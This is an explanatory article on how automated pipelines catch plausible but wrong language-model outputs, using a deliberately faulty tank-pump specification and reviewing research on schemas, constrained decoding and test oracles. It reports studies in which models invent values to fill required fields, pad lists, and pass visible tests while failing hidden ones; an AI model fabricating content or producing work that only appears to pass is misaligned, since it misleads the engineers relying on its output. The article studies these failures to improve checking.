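# Catching plausible but wrong outputs from language models in automated engineering pipelines

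## What a plausible but wrong output is, and why it gets through

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text with likely words. Much of the training text is source code and configuration, so these models can also write software. Engineering teams use them to write functions, configuration files and design documents, which other software often uses before anyone has read them. Such a chain of automated steps is called a pipeline.

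A pipeline starts with a requirement, which is a statement of what the people who commissioned the work need, usually in ordinary language and often incomplete. A model turns the requirement into code or a structured specification, which is a machine-readable description of a design or task, typically in a format such as JSON or YAML. The output then goes through checks, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject it, such as parsers, compilers and test suites. The gate is the full set of checks that an output must pass before the pipeline uses it. An output that passes the gate goes into a build, a cloud account or a machine on a factory floor.

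Engineers have relied on compiler output for decades, though hardly anyone reads it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the software security company Trail of Bits, explains that a compiler preserves a program's meaning when it changes its form, whereas a language model comes with no such guarantee. Any assurance about a model's output therefore has to come from the gate or from a human reader. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observe in *SpecBench* that coding agents, models that write, run and revise code over many steps, now produce more code than any developer can review, leaving the test suite as the only oversight.

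Researchers who study automatic bug repair have long called a patch "plausible" if it compiles and passes every available test, and reserved "correct" for a stronger standard, as *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) explains. Similarly, a plausible but wrong output passes the checks in place but fails the requirement. Whether an output fits this description depends on the checks as much as on the output itself, because the right additional check would reject the same file.

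### An invented example: the tank pump

In a simple invented example, a pump fills a tank. The requirement is that the pump starts when the tank level is at 20% and stops at 80%. If the level reaches 90%, the pump must stop and stay stopped until an operator resets it. Plant engineers call the emergency stop at 90% a "trip".

A model returns a JSON specification:

```json
{
  "level_sensor": "LT1",
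  "start_level": 20,
  "stop_level": "80%",
  "trip_level": 90,
  "alarms": [{ "name": "high_level", "sensor": "LT2", "above": 90 }]
}
```

It also returns a control function, shown here in Python. The controller calls the function several times a second and uses the result to turn the pump on or off.

```python
def control(level, running, spec):
    if level >= spec["trip_level"]:
        return False              # emergency stop
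    if level >= spec["stop_level"]:
        return False
    if level <= spec["start_level"]:
        if not running:
            start_delay_timer(5)  # avoid rapid switching
        return True
    return running
```

Both pieces look competent, and they contain five faults:

1. The stop level is the text "80%" instead of the number 80.
2. The alarm names a sensor, LT2, that the plant does not have.
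3. The code calls a timer that the target controller lacks.
4. The trip is not held. Nothing in the function remembers that the level reached 90%, so the pump restarts at 20% without a reset.
5. A failed sensor that reads zero keeps the pump running, however full the tank is. The requirement has no line about failed sensors.

### Four kinds of fault

A malformed output breaks the format that the next step expects. For example, a JSON field that should hold a number might contain the text "80%". The file is still valid JSON, but software that compares that text with a number will crash or, in some languages, quietly get the comparison wrong.

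In an internally inconsistent output, each part is well formed, but the parts do not fit together or do not match the inventories they draw on. LT2 is a valid sensor name and is wrong only because the plant's equipment list has no LT2. The timer call has the same sort of fault, since it does not match the controller's function library.

An incomplete output lacks something it needs. Here, the function has no branch for a dead sensor because the people who wrote the requirement left that case out.

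The last kind of output is internally consistent but does not do what was asked. The function that restarts automatically after a trip would suit a different plant, whose owner accepted that behaviour. The fault appears only when someone compares what the function does with the sentence about the operator's reset.

These categories overlap. The unheld trip could equally be called an omission, since a single remembered value would fix it. Bai and colleagues had the same difficulty sorting security failures in code written by seven agent frameworks, so they assigned each case to its dominant mechanism. Of 170 insecure patches that parsed and passed the functional checks, they classed 48.2% as omissions, 30.6% as new vulnerabilities introduced by the repair, and 21.2% as defences too weak to work. In one omission, the agent was asked to fix code that built a shell command from outside input.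 It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because all seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures rather than a representative sample. Still, omissions are probably the failures a gate would miss most easily.

The difference between the unheld trip and the dead sensor can be described with notation from Sion and April (2026). *Who Verifies the Builder?* builds on older work in requirements engineering and distinguishes four things: the requirement R, the written specification S, the assumptions W about the environment, and the program P. Development has succeeded when P satisfies S, and S and W together guarantee R. S is whatever text the program is supposed to implement, which for the pump is the requirement's own sentence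 rather than the model's JSON file. In the unheld trip, P doesn't satisfy S, and a good enough check of the program against the text can find the error. The dead sensor makes W false. Everyone assumed that the reading equals the level, and comparing P with S can't expose a false assumption that both share.

### Why the gate lets them through

A check covers only the properties that someone wrote into it, so it can miss an omission. For example, a check that every alarm names a real sensor rejects the pump specification because its only alarm names LT2, which is not a real sensor. If that alarm is deleted, the specification is less useful, but it passes the check because an empty list contains no alarm with a bad sensor.

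Tests can also let wrong outputs through. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study of 212 open-source commits, replaced human-written changes with model-written ones, reran the projects' test suites and then inspected every change by hand. Failed bug fixes and missing features could go unnoticed because the suites had no test for them. Some of the wrong answers were patches that changed nothing, which can pass a suite that doesn't test the new behaviour.

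Wrong outputs can also get through because the checks don't test what they are meant to test. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of incidents in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests. In one incident, 67 of the system's automatic checks were found to have been executing empty strings for months. In another, a component looked for a file in three places, all wrong for the production machine, and silently fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Its tests kept passing because their author had laid out the test files according to the same mistaken assumption. This is one operator's account of one system, and Wu collected only failures that had stayed silent, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how many faults the tests did stop.

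Partly because of how language models learn, their wrong outputs are seldom random noise that a gate would catch easily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation both reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty. If a grader gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the score. A gate can unintentionally create the same incentive. Under a rule that every alarm must name a sensor, a blank field fails and an invented LT2 passes. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem in coding agents, which passed nearly all the tests they could see but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The developer Simon Willison notes that model-written code tends to have good variable names, convincing comments and a logical structure, which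 can lull a human reviewer into a false sense of security.

When a requirement leaves something open, a human programmer may ask about it, but a model usually fills the gap and carries on. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave 72 participants ChatGPT-4o and one of two short Python tasks. One task was to suggest free meeting times within "typical working hours", with no definition of those hours. A third of the participants went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a light template with goals, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest had to write down much more: what must always hold, what must never happen, edge cases, and how to break ties.

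Every participant confirmed that the code passed their own tests before handing it in. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each submission. Submissions from the unprepared group failed 21.5 of them on average, those from the light-template group 19.7 and those from the detailed group 11.4. Only one of the 72 submissions passed all 33. The unprepared group overestimated their hidden-test scores by about 23 percentage points on average.

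Some of the failures are disagreements about an unstated rule, because the hidden tests drew partly on "plausible domain rules" that no participant had seen. Those failures arguably still count, since a real plant has unstated rules too. The raw difference between the groups was large, but the adjusted difference between the detailed and unprepared groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Onagh and Nayebi also report that detailed specifications improved people's judgement of their own code, but the error seems to have changed direction instead. The detailed group underestimated its score by 22 points after the first round, which is a safer error than overestimating it when deciding whether to release code.

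Finally, most tests exercise a program's normal behavior. In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded each time a method raised an exception, the standard signal that something has gone wrong. Among methods that raised any exceptions, the median method did so in 10% of calls. Tests called one calendar function, which must reject month numbers outside 1 to 12, 221 times, but only three of those calls used an invalid month. Hora and Fraser point out that an exception is not always a sign of trouble (one method in their sample raised one in 98% of calls), so the 10% figure is only a loose measure of how much tests neglect error cases.

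Tests written by models show the same bias. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests covered true-or-false values in more than 93% of the cases where they were relevant, but missing ("null") inputs in 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%.

A sensible tester would try the pump function at levels of 10%, 50%, 80% and 92%, and once the "80%" and the timer are fixed, it gives the right answer at all four. To reveal that the trip isn't held, a test has to raise the level above 90%, let it fall to 20% and check that the pump stays off. Testing will reveal the dead sensor problem only if someone thinks to include that case.

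### The oracle problem

Suppose a tester does think of it and feeds the function a reading of zero. The function returns "run". That is correct if the tank is empty. If the sensor has failed, it is presumably wrong, but the requirement does not specify what should happen then, so someone has to decide.

An oracle is a source of the right answer for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Tools that generate test inputs have improved for decades, but that progress doesn't supply the expected outputs. Some oracles take no work to build. A crash, for example, is nearly always wrong, whatever the program is for. Other oracles come from a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or known relations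 between outputs. When none of these is available, Barr and colleagues write, the last source is a person who knows what the system is for.

They also define two terms that apply directly to gates. Both compare a practical oracle D with a perfect oracle G, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if G accepts everything D accepts, and complete if D accepts everything G accepts. An unsound oracle accepts some wrong behaviour, and an incomplete one rejects some correct behaviour. In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete.

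Models are better at writing test inputs than oracles, which determine whether the output is correct. *Nexus* (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests from plain descriptions and sorted the faulty ones by cause. On each of seven benchmarks, about 80% or more of the faulty tests had a reasonable input and a wrong expected output. Much stronger agents struggle with a harder version of this task. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6, on 291 tasks that required building checks from a written specification. None built faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. When the researchers substituted scenarios proven to trigger the missed violations, the checks still missed most of them, so better inputs would not have helped in those cases.

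Tests can miss a wrong output when their expected answers are derived from the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews evidence that model-written tests tend to record what a program does rather than what its developers intended. A test derived from the pump function would assert that the pump starts at 15% after a trip, and it would pass. Writing code and tests separately does not help if both rest on the same misreading of the requirement, because the two can then, as Sion and April put it, agree with each other while both disagree with the specification.

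### What Rice's theorem rules out

There is also a mathematical limit, which people often overstate. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as never running the pump above 90%. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

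Suppose a procedure could decide that property for every program. Take any program Q, and build a controller that first runs Q and, if Q finishes, switches the pump on at 95%. This controller breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the procedure to decide whether any given program finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already shown to be undecidable.

So no checker can take an arbitrary program, always return an answer and always be right. A checker can avoid this limit by dropping one of those requirements. It may return "don't know", reject some safe programs to be sure of catching every unsafe one, or accept only programs in a restricted language. Particular programs can also be proved correct. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on under-specified software, lists several real systems, including Amazon's Cedar, that have benefited from verification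 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The pump function's behaviour can be established without a proof. The level is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the pump is either on or off, so the function has 202 possible inputs for a given specification, and a script can list its output for every one. The list would show that the function returns "run" at a reading of zero, but not whether "run" is wrong. Rice's theorem concerns the analysis of behaviour, while the oracle problem concerns the standard for judging it. For most pipeline outputs, that standard is harder to obtain than the analysis.

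*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) gets around undecidability in practice by estimating how likely a program is to be wrong on a typical input, rather than deciding whether it is right on all inputs. Typical inputs are drawn from a distribution that represents expected use. Given an oracle, sampling can estimate this probability with little computation, but rare inputs hardly affect the result. For example, if a sensor fails once in ten million readings, a pump-control program that floods the building on that reading would still score almost perfectly.

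### False acceptance, false rejection and the escape rate

A check can fail in two ways: it can accept a wrong output (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The escape rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and it is the figure that matters to whoever uses the outputs.

It depends on three quantities. Let w be the share of all outputs that are wrong, a the share of wrong outputs that the gate accepts, and r the share of correct outputs that it refuses. Wrong outputs that get through make up wa of the total. Correct outputs that get through make up (1 − w)(1 − r). The escape rate is the first amount divided by the sum of both:

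escape rate = wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − r))

If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a gate catches 90% of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the good ones, then w = 0.1, a = 0.1 and r = 0.02.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 900 | 180 | 1,080 |
| Accepted | 100 | 8,820 | 8,920 |

Of the 8,920 accepted outputs, 100 are wrong, an escape rate of 1.1%. The rate is this low, even though the gate misses one wrong output in ten, because most outputs were right before the check. On a harder task where half the outputs are wrong, the same gate would have an escape rate of 9.3%. The escape rate therefore depends on the model and the tasks as well as the checks.

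The share of wrong outputs varies widely. In Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, which used loose requirements and an older model, 71 of 72 submissions failed at least one hidden test. Sion and April gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 precise specifications for three small services, five times each, and all 15 programs passed every hidden test.

False rejections barely affect the escape rate. If the gate rejected 20% of good outputs instead of 2%, the escape rate would rise from 1.1% to 1.4%. But false rejections can waste a lot of work. Sion and April had a fresh instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5 write tests for programs that another instance of the same model had written, without seeing that instance's conversation. Used as a gate, those tests blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after Sion and April corrected for a defect in their test harness. Under 1% of the tests were wrong, but a single wrong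 test is enough to block a release.

Some wrong outputs are easier to catch than others, which the formula does not account for. A gate made of format checks might stop every "80%" but miss every unheld trip. The 100 wrong outputs that get through would then mostly be incomplete or do something other than what was asked, whatever the mix among the original 1,000. The pipeline's log records 8,920 acceptances and 1,080 refusals but does not identify which acceptances were wrong, so finding the 100 requires an oracle that the gate did not have.

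## Checking the form: parsing, schemas and constrained decoding

The quickest check is to parse the output, which takes milliseconds and requires no knowledge of the task. A parser reads text according to a language's rules and stops with an error when the text breaks one, for example by missing a bracket. Both pump files pass this check. The text "80%" is valid JSON, and the call to a timer that the controller doesn't have is valid Python, because a parser doesn't check whether the functions a program calls exist.

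The next check compares the parsed document with a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a document has and what types and ranges they may take. This one for the pump uses JSON Schema, a widely used standard:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "level_sensor": { "type": "string" },
    "start_level": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 },
    "stop_level":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 },
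    "trip_level":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 },
    "alarms": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 1,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "name":   { "type": "string" },
          "sensor": { "type": "string" },
          "above":  { "type": "integer" }
        },
        "required": ["name", "sensor", "above"]
      }
    }
  },
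  "required": ["level_sensor", "start_level", "stop_level",
               "trip_level", "alarms"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator, the program that makes the comparison, rejects the pump specification with a message such as `'80%' is not of type 'integer'`. That catches fault 1 before anything runs. The same schema would reject a stop level of 800 or a file with no trip level. Its `required` and `additionalProperties: false` lines are easy to forget. Fields in JSON Schema are optional unless the `required` list names them, and without `additionalProperties: false` a validator ignores fields it doesn't recognise, including misspelt ones.

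The schema check misses the other four faults. LT2 passes because the schema only requires a sensor name to be a string, and the control function isn't part of the document. Standard JSON Schema also can't require the start level to be below the stop level, so rules that link several fields need a separate check. An engineer can conclude from a pass that the file has the right fields, with values of the right type and range, but not that the values are correct.

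### Constrained decoding

Many model services now apply the schema while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would violate the schema before the software picks.

The software first compiles the schema into a form it can follow as the text grows. Outlines, an open-source library, turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states that each list the characters allowed next. XGrammar, a competing library, compiles a grammar. At each step the software works out which tokens could legally come next and masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and samples a token from them. That token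 moves the machine to its next state, and the loop repeats until the document is complete.

Suppose the model has just written `"stop_level":` and gives a probability of 0.6 to an opening quotation mark, 0.3 to `80` and 0.1 to `0`. The quotation mark would begin the string "80%", but the schema requires an integer, so constrained decoding blocks it and prevents Fault 1. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.4, so the probability of `80` rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and that of `0` to 0.25.

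The `0` is more troublesome. The model may have taken levels to be fractions and started to write 0.8. The mask blocks the decimal point because an integer can't contain one, so the file ends up with a stop level of 0. That passes the schema, but the pump never starts. A validator run on the finished text would have rejected 0.8 with an error, whereas the mask turned it into a plausible value that raises no error.

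Constrained decoding is rarely too slow to use. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and slowed four of the five models tested by 9 to 13%.

### Schema features that tools don't enforce

Some parts of JSON Schema are much harder to enforce during generation than others. The company .txt, which sells a constrained-decoding engine, explains why in an article for the standard's site, JSON Schema (2025). A finite-state machine can handle types and fixed lists of values, but for nested brackets an engine must track which ones are still open. To enforce `uniqueItems`, which bans duplicates in a list, it must track every earlier item, and with `if`/`then`/`else` or `dependentRequired` the rules for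 one field depend on another. According to .txt, no engine enforced these keywords during generation as of December 2025. A comparison table in the company's documentation (dottxt) shows no support for `if`/`then`/`else`, `oneOf` or `not` at OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini. Because .txt competes with these providers, the table is worth checking against their own pages.

Services may also fail to enforce simpler limits. Databricks' *Structured outputs* documentation says that its model services don't enforce limits on the length or size of objects and arrays. Amazon's Bedrock service can't enforce a minimum list length above 1. OpenAI's rules, which a user quotes in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, make every field required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to let its value be `null`.

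A pipeline should validate the finished output against the full schema even when the provider promises conformance. The programming library Effect removes the constraints that a provider can't handle, then checks the response against them itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the promise also doesn't cover refusals or responses cut off before the JSON is complete.

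### How far valid form is from correct content

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared every returned field with a human-written answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting transcripts. The models received the scans and meetings as text, so their ability to read images or recognize speech didn't affect the results. Singh and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could.

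| Source | Best exact-value accuracy | Model | Its schema pass rate | Its partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Scanned documents | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.4 produced schema-valid JSON for 99.9% of the Wikipedia questions, but under half of its responses (48.6%) were right in every field.

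The benchmark has seven metrics. Four concern form: whether the output fits the schema, whether the expected fields are present, whether there are extra ones, and whether the types are right. The main metric for content is exact-value accuracy, the share of expected fields whose value matches the answer key exactly. It penalizes harmless variants. "United States" scores zero if the key has "American", as do the right list items in a different order, because the scoring compares lists position by position.

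The partial-credit score counts shared words instead, so it can give partial credit to a wrong value. One model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the transcript supported "15 to 35 years". That answer is wrong, but it scores 0.57 out of 1 under the benchmark's formula. The last metric is the share of responses that match the key completely. Neither content score exactly measures the share of correct values, but both are below half on the transcripts, so harmless variants probably explain only part of the shortfall. Another part comes from a scoring rule that gives zero for every value in a response that fails the schema.

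Enforcing the schema during generation barely improved the content. In a test of three models on the transcripts, exact-value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. The absolute scores will soon be out of date, since newer models that are free to reason may do better, and JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, includes its own model in the ranking. The gap between form and content is a more reliable result because it appeared in all 21 models.

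*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models on extracting data from emails and found that the prompting strategies that got valid structure out of weaker models also increased the number of wrong values. Part of that increase may occur because an answer that doesn't parse has no values to mark wrong. The increase still matters in a pipeline, because a parser that stops malformed files will let through valid files with wrong values.

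### How a required field invites an invented value

In Chavan's study, five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) each did 14 structured-output tasks with and without constrained decoding. Four of them broke the schema on one to three tasks each without it, and none did with it. On a receipt task without constrained decoding, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", which is the same kind of error as fault 1. Constrained decoding made them write the prices as numbers, and the numbers were correct.

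Another task needed two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made only the search call, and the mask didn't change this because the schema required only one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Fourteen hand-made tasks are too few for reliable percentages, but the email shows the mechanism. Once the model has written the name of a required text field, it has to write text next. It can't leave the field out or stop to explain that it has nothing to put there. Constrained decoding moves the probability of those options to the strings that are still allowed, including a row of numbers.

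In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had responded to a social media post. The models could see that it had 12,400 likes but could not see any replies. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a JSON form with a required "sentiment" field, it made one up in all 40 trials. The form had less room to raise this rate for many of the other models, because most of the open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download) invented a reaction in prose too, usually in more than 80% of trials.

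The type of field also matters. In a second test, Usman gave the models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in either form and explained why in prose. That response is honest, but a pipeline's parser would reject it as malformed, and a mask would have prevented the model from writing it.

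### Do constraints damage answers?

Constraints may also make models worse at the task itself. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 10 to 30% losses and attributes them to the mask. A model that would naturally begin "The answer is" may give an opening brace a probability close to zero. The mask forces the brace anyway, and the model then has to generate the rest of the output from that unlikely start.

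Their remedy is to let the model answer freely first. The software then adds that draft to the prompt and runs a second, masked pass. With the draft in the prompt, the brace is no longer an unlikely next token. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of answers that were both right and in the valid format rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion.

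To separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt, Reddy and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter model on competition maths in three ways. It scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% with a prompt for JSON output, and 47.6% with the JSON prompt and the mask together. The drop with the mask is largely due to the scoring, which accepted a right answer in any format, so without the mask, answers reasoned in prose instead of JSON still earned full credit. When the answer also had to be valid JSON, the model scored 47.0% with the JSON prompt alone, against 47.6% with the mask. Across all six models in the study, the mask changed that stricter score by less than 4 points, mostly upwards.

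In October 2026 Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that masking does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and any prior reasoning stay fixed. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the legal tokens at each step on the way to the correct answer. The mask divides each token's probability by the matching Z, as it did with the 0.4 for the pump, so

P(correct, masked) = P(correct, unmasked) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

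Each Z is at most 1, so masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer. The proof assumes that the correct answer is legal. If a schema offers a fixed list of values and the right one is missing, masked accuracy is zero. The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong.

Reddy and colleagues derive the same equation but draw a more pessimistic conclusion, because the mask also raises the probability of valid but wrong answers, sometimes by more than it raises that of the right one. Both conclusions are correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers in prose 70% of the time and is right in 90% of those answers. The other 30% of the time it goes straight to JSON and is right in half. It scores 78% if any format counts and 15% if only JSON does. With a mask that rules out prose, it scores 50% under either rule, which is 28 points lower if any format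 counts and 35 points higher if only JSON does. A pipeline that can only read JSON therefore does benefit from the mask, but the model would score close to 90% if it wrote its answer in prose first and then converted it to JSON.

The experiments of Nguyen and colleagues are consistent with this. Masks improved accuracy when everything else was fixed. The gain reached 17.4% when the constraint included information about the answer, such as its exact number of letters. On that letter task, however, five of six models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely and formatted the answer afterwards.

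*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also found that asking for a format caused most of the drop in scores. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a structured format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced that format. Some losses were larger. On competition maths in JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points without the mask and 15.6 with it. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing in JSON.

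Haiku 4.5 did far worse in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), where its score on hard maths problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, with no mask applied. Fan's prompt required many more fields, including a verification of each step, and much of the drop came from answers that hit the length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score did not drop with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a still harder competition, but the difference was only 7 problems out of 133.

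The mask itself seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, except perhaps in weaker models. Most of the loss comes from making a model work out an answer and format it at the same time, so the loss should be small for tasks that need little reasoning.

### Designing the schema

The obvious response is to let the model reason before the constrained part begins, either in a built-in reasoning mode or in a free-text field, or to leave the formatting to a second call. A free-text field has to come before the answer because the model writes from start to finish, so later reasoning can't improve the answer. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, while using roughly twice the tokens.

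Every required field should also allow the value "not stated". If the pump schema had a required field for what to do when the sensor fails, with only the choices "stop" and "keep running", the model would have to pick one even though the requirement doesn't mention failed sensors. Its guess would then look like a deliberate decision. If "not stated" were allowed, fault 5 could appear in the file as a gap for an engineer to fill.

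An explicit value also makes errors easier to diagnose than a missing field does. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for document extraction, counts a value where the answer key has `null` as an invention, and an absent field where the key has a value as an omission. But some models often invent an answer even when they can report that evidence is missing. Given an "insufficient evidence" option, GPT-5.5 always chose it and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did, while all nine open-weight models in Usman's test still invented reactions in at least 60% of trials. When masking was on but still allowed the option, five of them never chose it for the fields that mattered. A team should therefore test its own model on unanswerable inputs before relying on the option.

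Minimum counts can catch omissions. A minimum of two calls would have ruled out Qwen3-0.6B's single call. But they can also lead models to add items that don't belong. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 documents with a known number of items. When a document held fewer items than the schema's minimum, merely showing the model that minimum raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5-9B added a passing remark and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

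When the decoder enforced the minimum number of items, models padded 90.1% of the lists. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this only to 51.0%. When the minimum was not enforced, telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the padding on average, but they then missed more of the real items.

A minimum is therefore safe only when an engineer knows the count before the model reads anything, as with a task that names two actions. The pump schema breaks this rule because `minItems: 1` requires at least one alarm, although the requirement never mentions any. That may be how LT2 got into the file.

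## Checking the meaning: cross-field rules, references, sources and missing items

Suppose the model has corrected the stop level to 80. The pump file now passes the schema, and the next checks compare its values with each other, with the plant and with the requirement. Many of these checks are a few lines of ordinary code. In the example below, `plant` holds facts exported from the plant's records, and the file has a new field, `fill_litres`, for the volume the pump adds in one cycle.

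```python
def meaning_errors(spec, plant):
    errors = []
    start = spec["start_level"]
    stop = spec["stop_level"]
    trip = spec["trip_level"]

    # relations between fields
    if not start < stop < trip:
        errors.append("need start < stop < trip")

    # physical limits: the level still rises after the pump stops
    if stop + plant["overrun"] >= trip:
        errors.append("a normal stop can run on into the trip")

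    # totals: recompute, then compare
    litres = (stop - start) * plant["tank_litres"] / 100
    if spec["fill_litres"] != litres:
        errors.append(f"fill_litres should be {litres}")

    # references and units
    names = [spec["level_sensor"]] + [a["sensor"] for a in spec["alarms"]]
    for name in names:
        if name not in plant["sensors"]:
            errors.append(f"no sensor called {name}")
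        elif plant["sensors"][name]["unit"] != "%":
            errors.append(f"{name} does not report in %")
    return errors
```

The ordering rule catches swapped fields. With start at 80 and stop at 20, both values are whole numbers in the right range, but the pump would switch off at 20% and never fill the tank. The overrun rule depends on how far the level in the particular plant rises after the pump stops. If water in the pipe adds another 3 points, a trip level of 82 would turn every normal cycle into an emergency stop.

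One cycle adds 60% of the volume of a 5,000-litre tank, so the script rejects any figure other than 3,000 litres. Dropping the field and letting software calculate the value would be even simpler.

Unit errors can be serious even when every number in the file is right. If LT1 reported depth in metres in a tank 5 metres tall, its reading would never exceed 5. The control function would treat a full tank as 5% full and keep the pump running.

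The script returns one error for the pump file, `no sensor called LT2`, which is fault 2. This check needs a list of sensors that is up to date and wasn't written by the model. The model's own list would probably include LT2 too, and an out-of-date list would reject a sensor fitted last week. The check also can't detect when a name on the list is the wrong one for the job. Replacing LT2 with LT1 clears the error, but the alarm then depends on the same sensor as the pump. If LT1 fails and reads zero, the pump keeps running and the alarm stays silent.

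Output that passes these checks has values that are consistent with each other and with the plant's records. The values may still differ from what the requirement asks for. For example, levels of 30, 70 and 95 with `fill_litres` at 2,000 would pass every rule above.

### Rules that cannot all hold

Sometimes no file could pass, because the rules themselves conflict. Suppose four people have each contributed one rule for a different tank:

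- The start level is at least 20.
- The stop level is at least 50 above the start level.
- The trip level is at least 10 above the stop level.
- The trip level is at most 75.

Any three of these rules can hold together, but all four can't, because the first three force the trip level up to 80. A constraint solver finds such conflicts automatically. It takes the rules as formulas and either returns values that satisfy them all or reports that none exist. If none exist, it can also return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of the rules that conflict on their own. A core is minimal if dropping any one rule from it removes the conflict. If these four rules were mixed with fifty harmless ones, the minimal core would still be these four, and an engineer could decide which to relax.

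When a model has translated the rules from prose, the conflict may lie in the translation instead. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) therefore sends the minimal core back to the model and asks it to reconcile those rules with the original text.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas. A solver found them consistent but flagged two as redundant. One requires the blood pump to stop and an alarm to be raised if the venous pressure falls below a lower limit. Another requirement is that the pressure always be at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If that requirement is taken literally, the alarm condition can never occur, so someone should check whether it is too strong.

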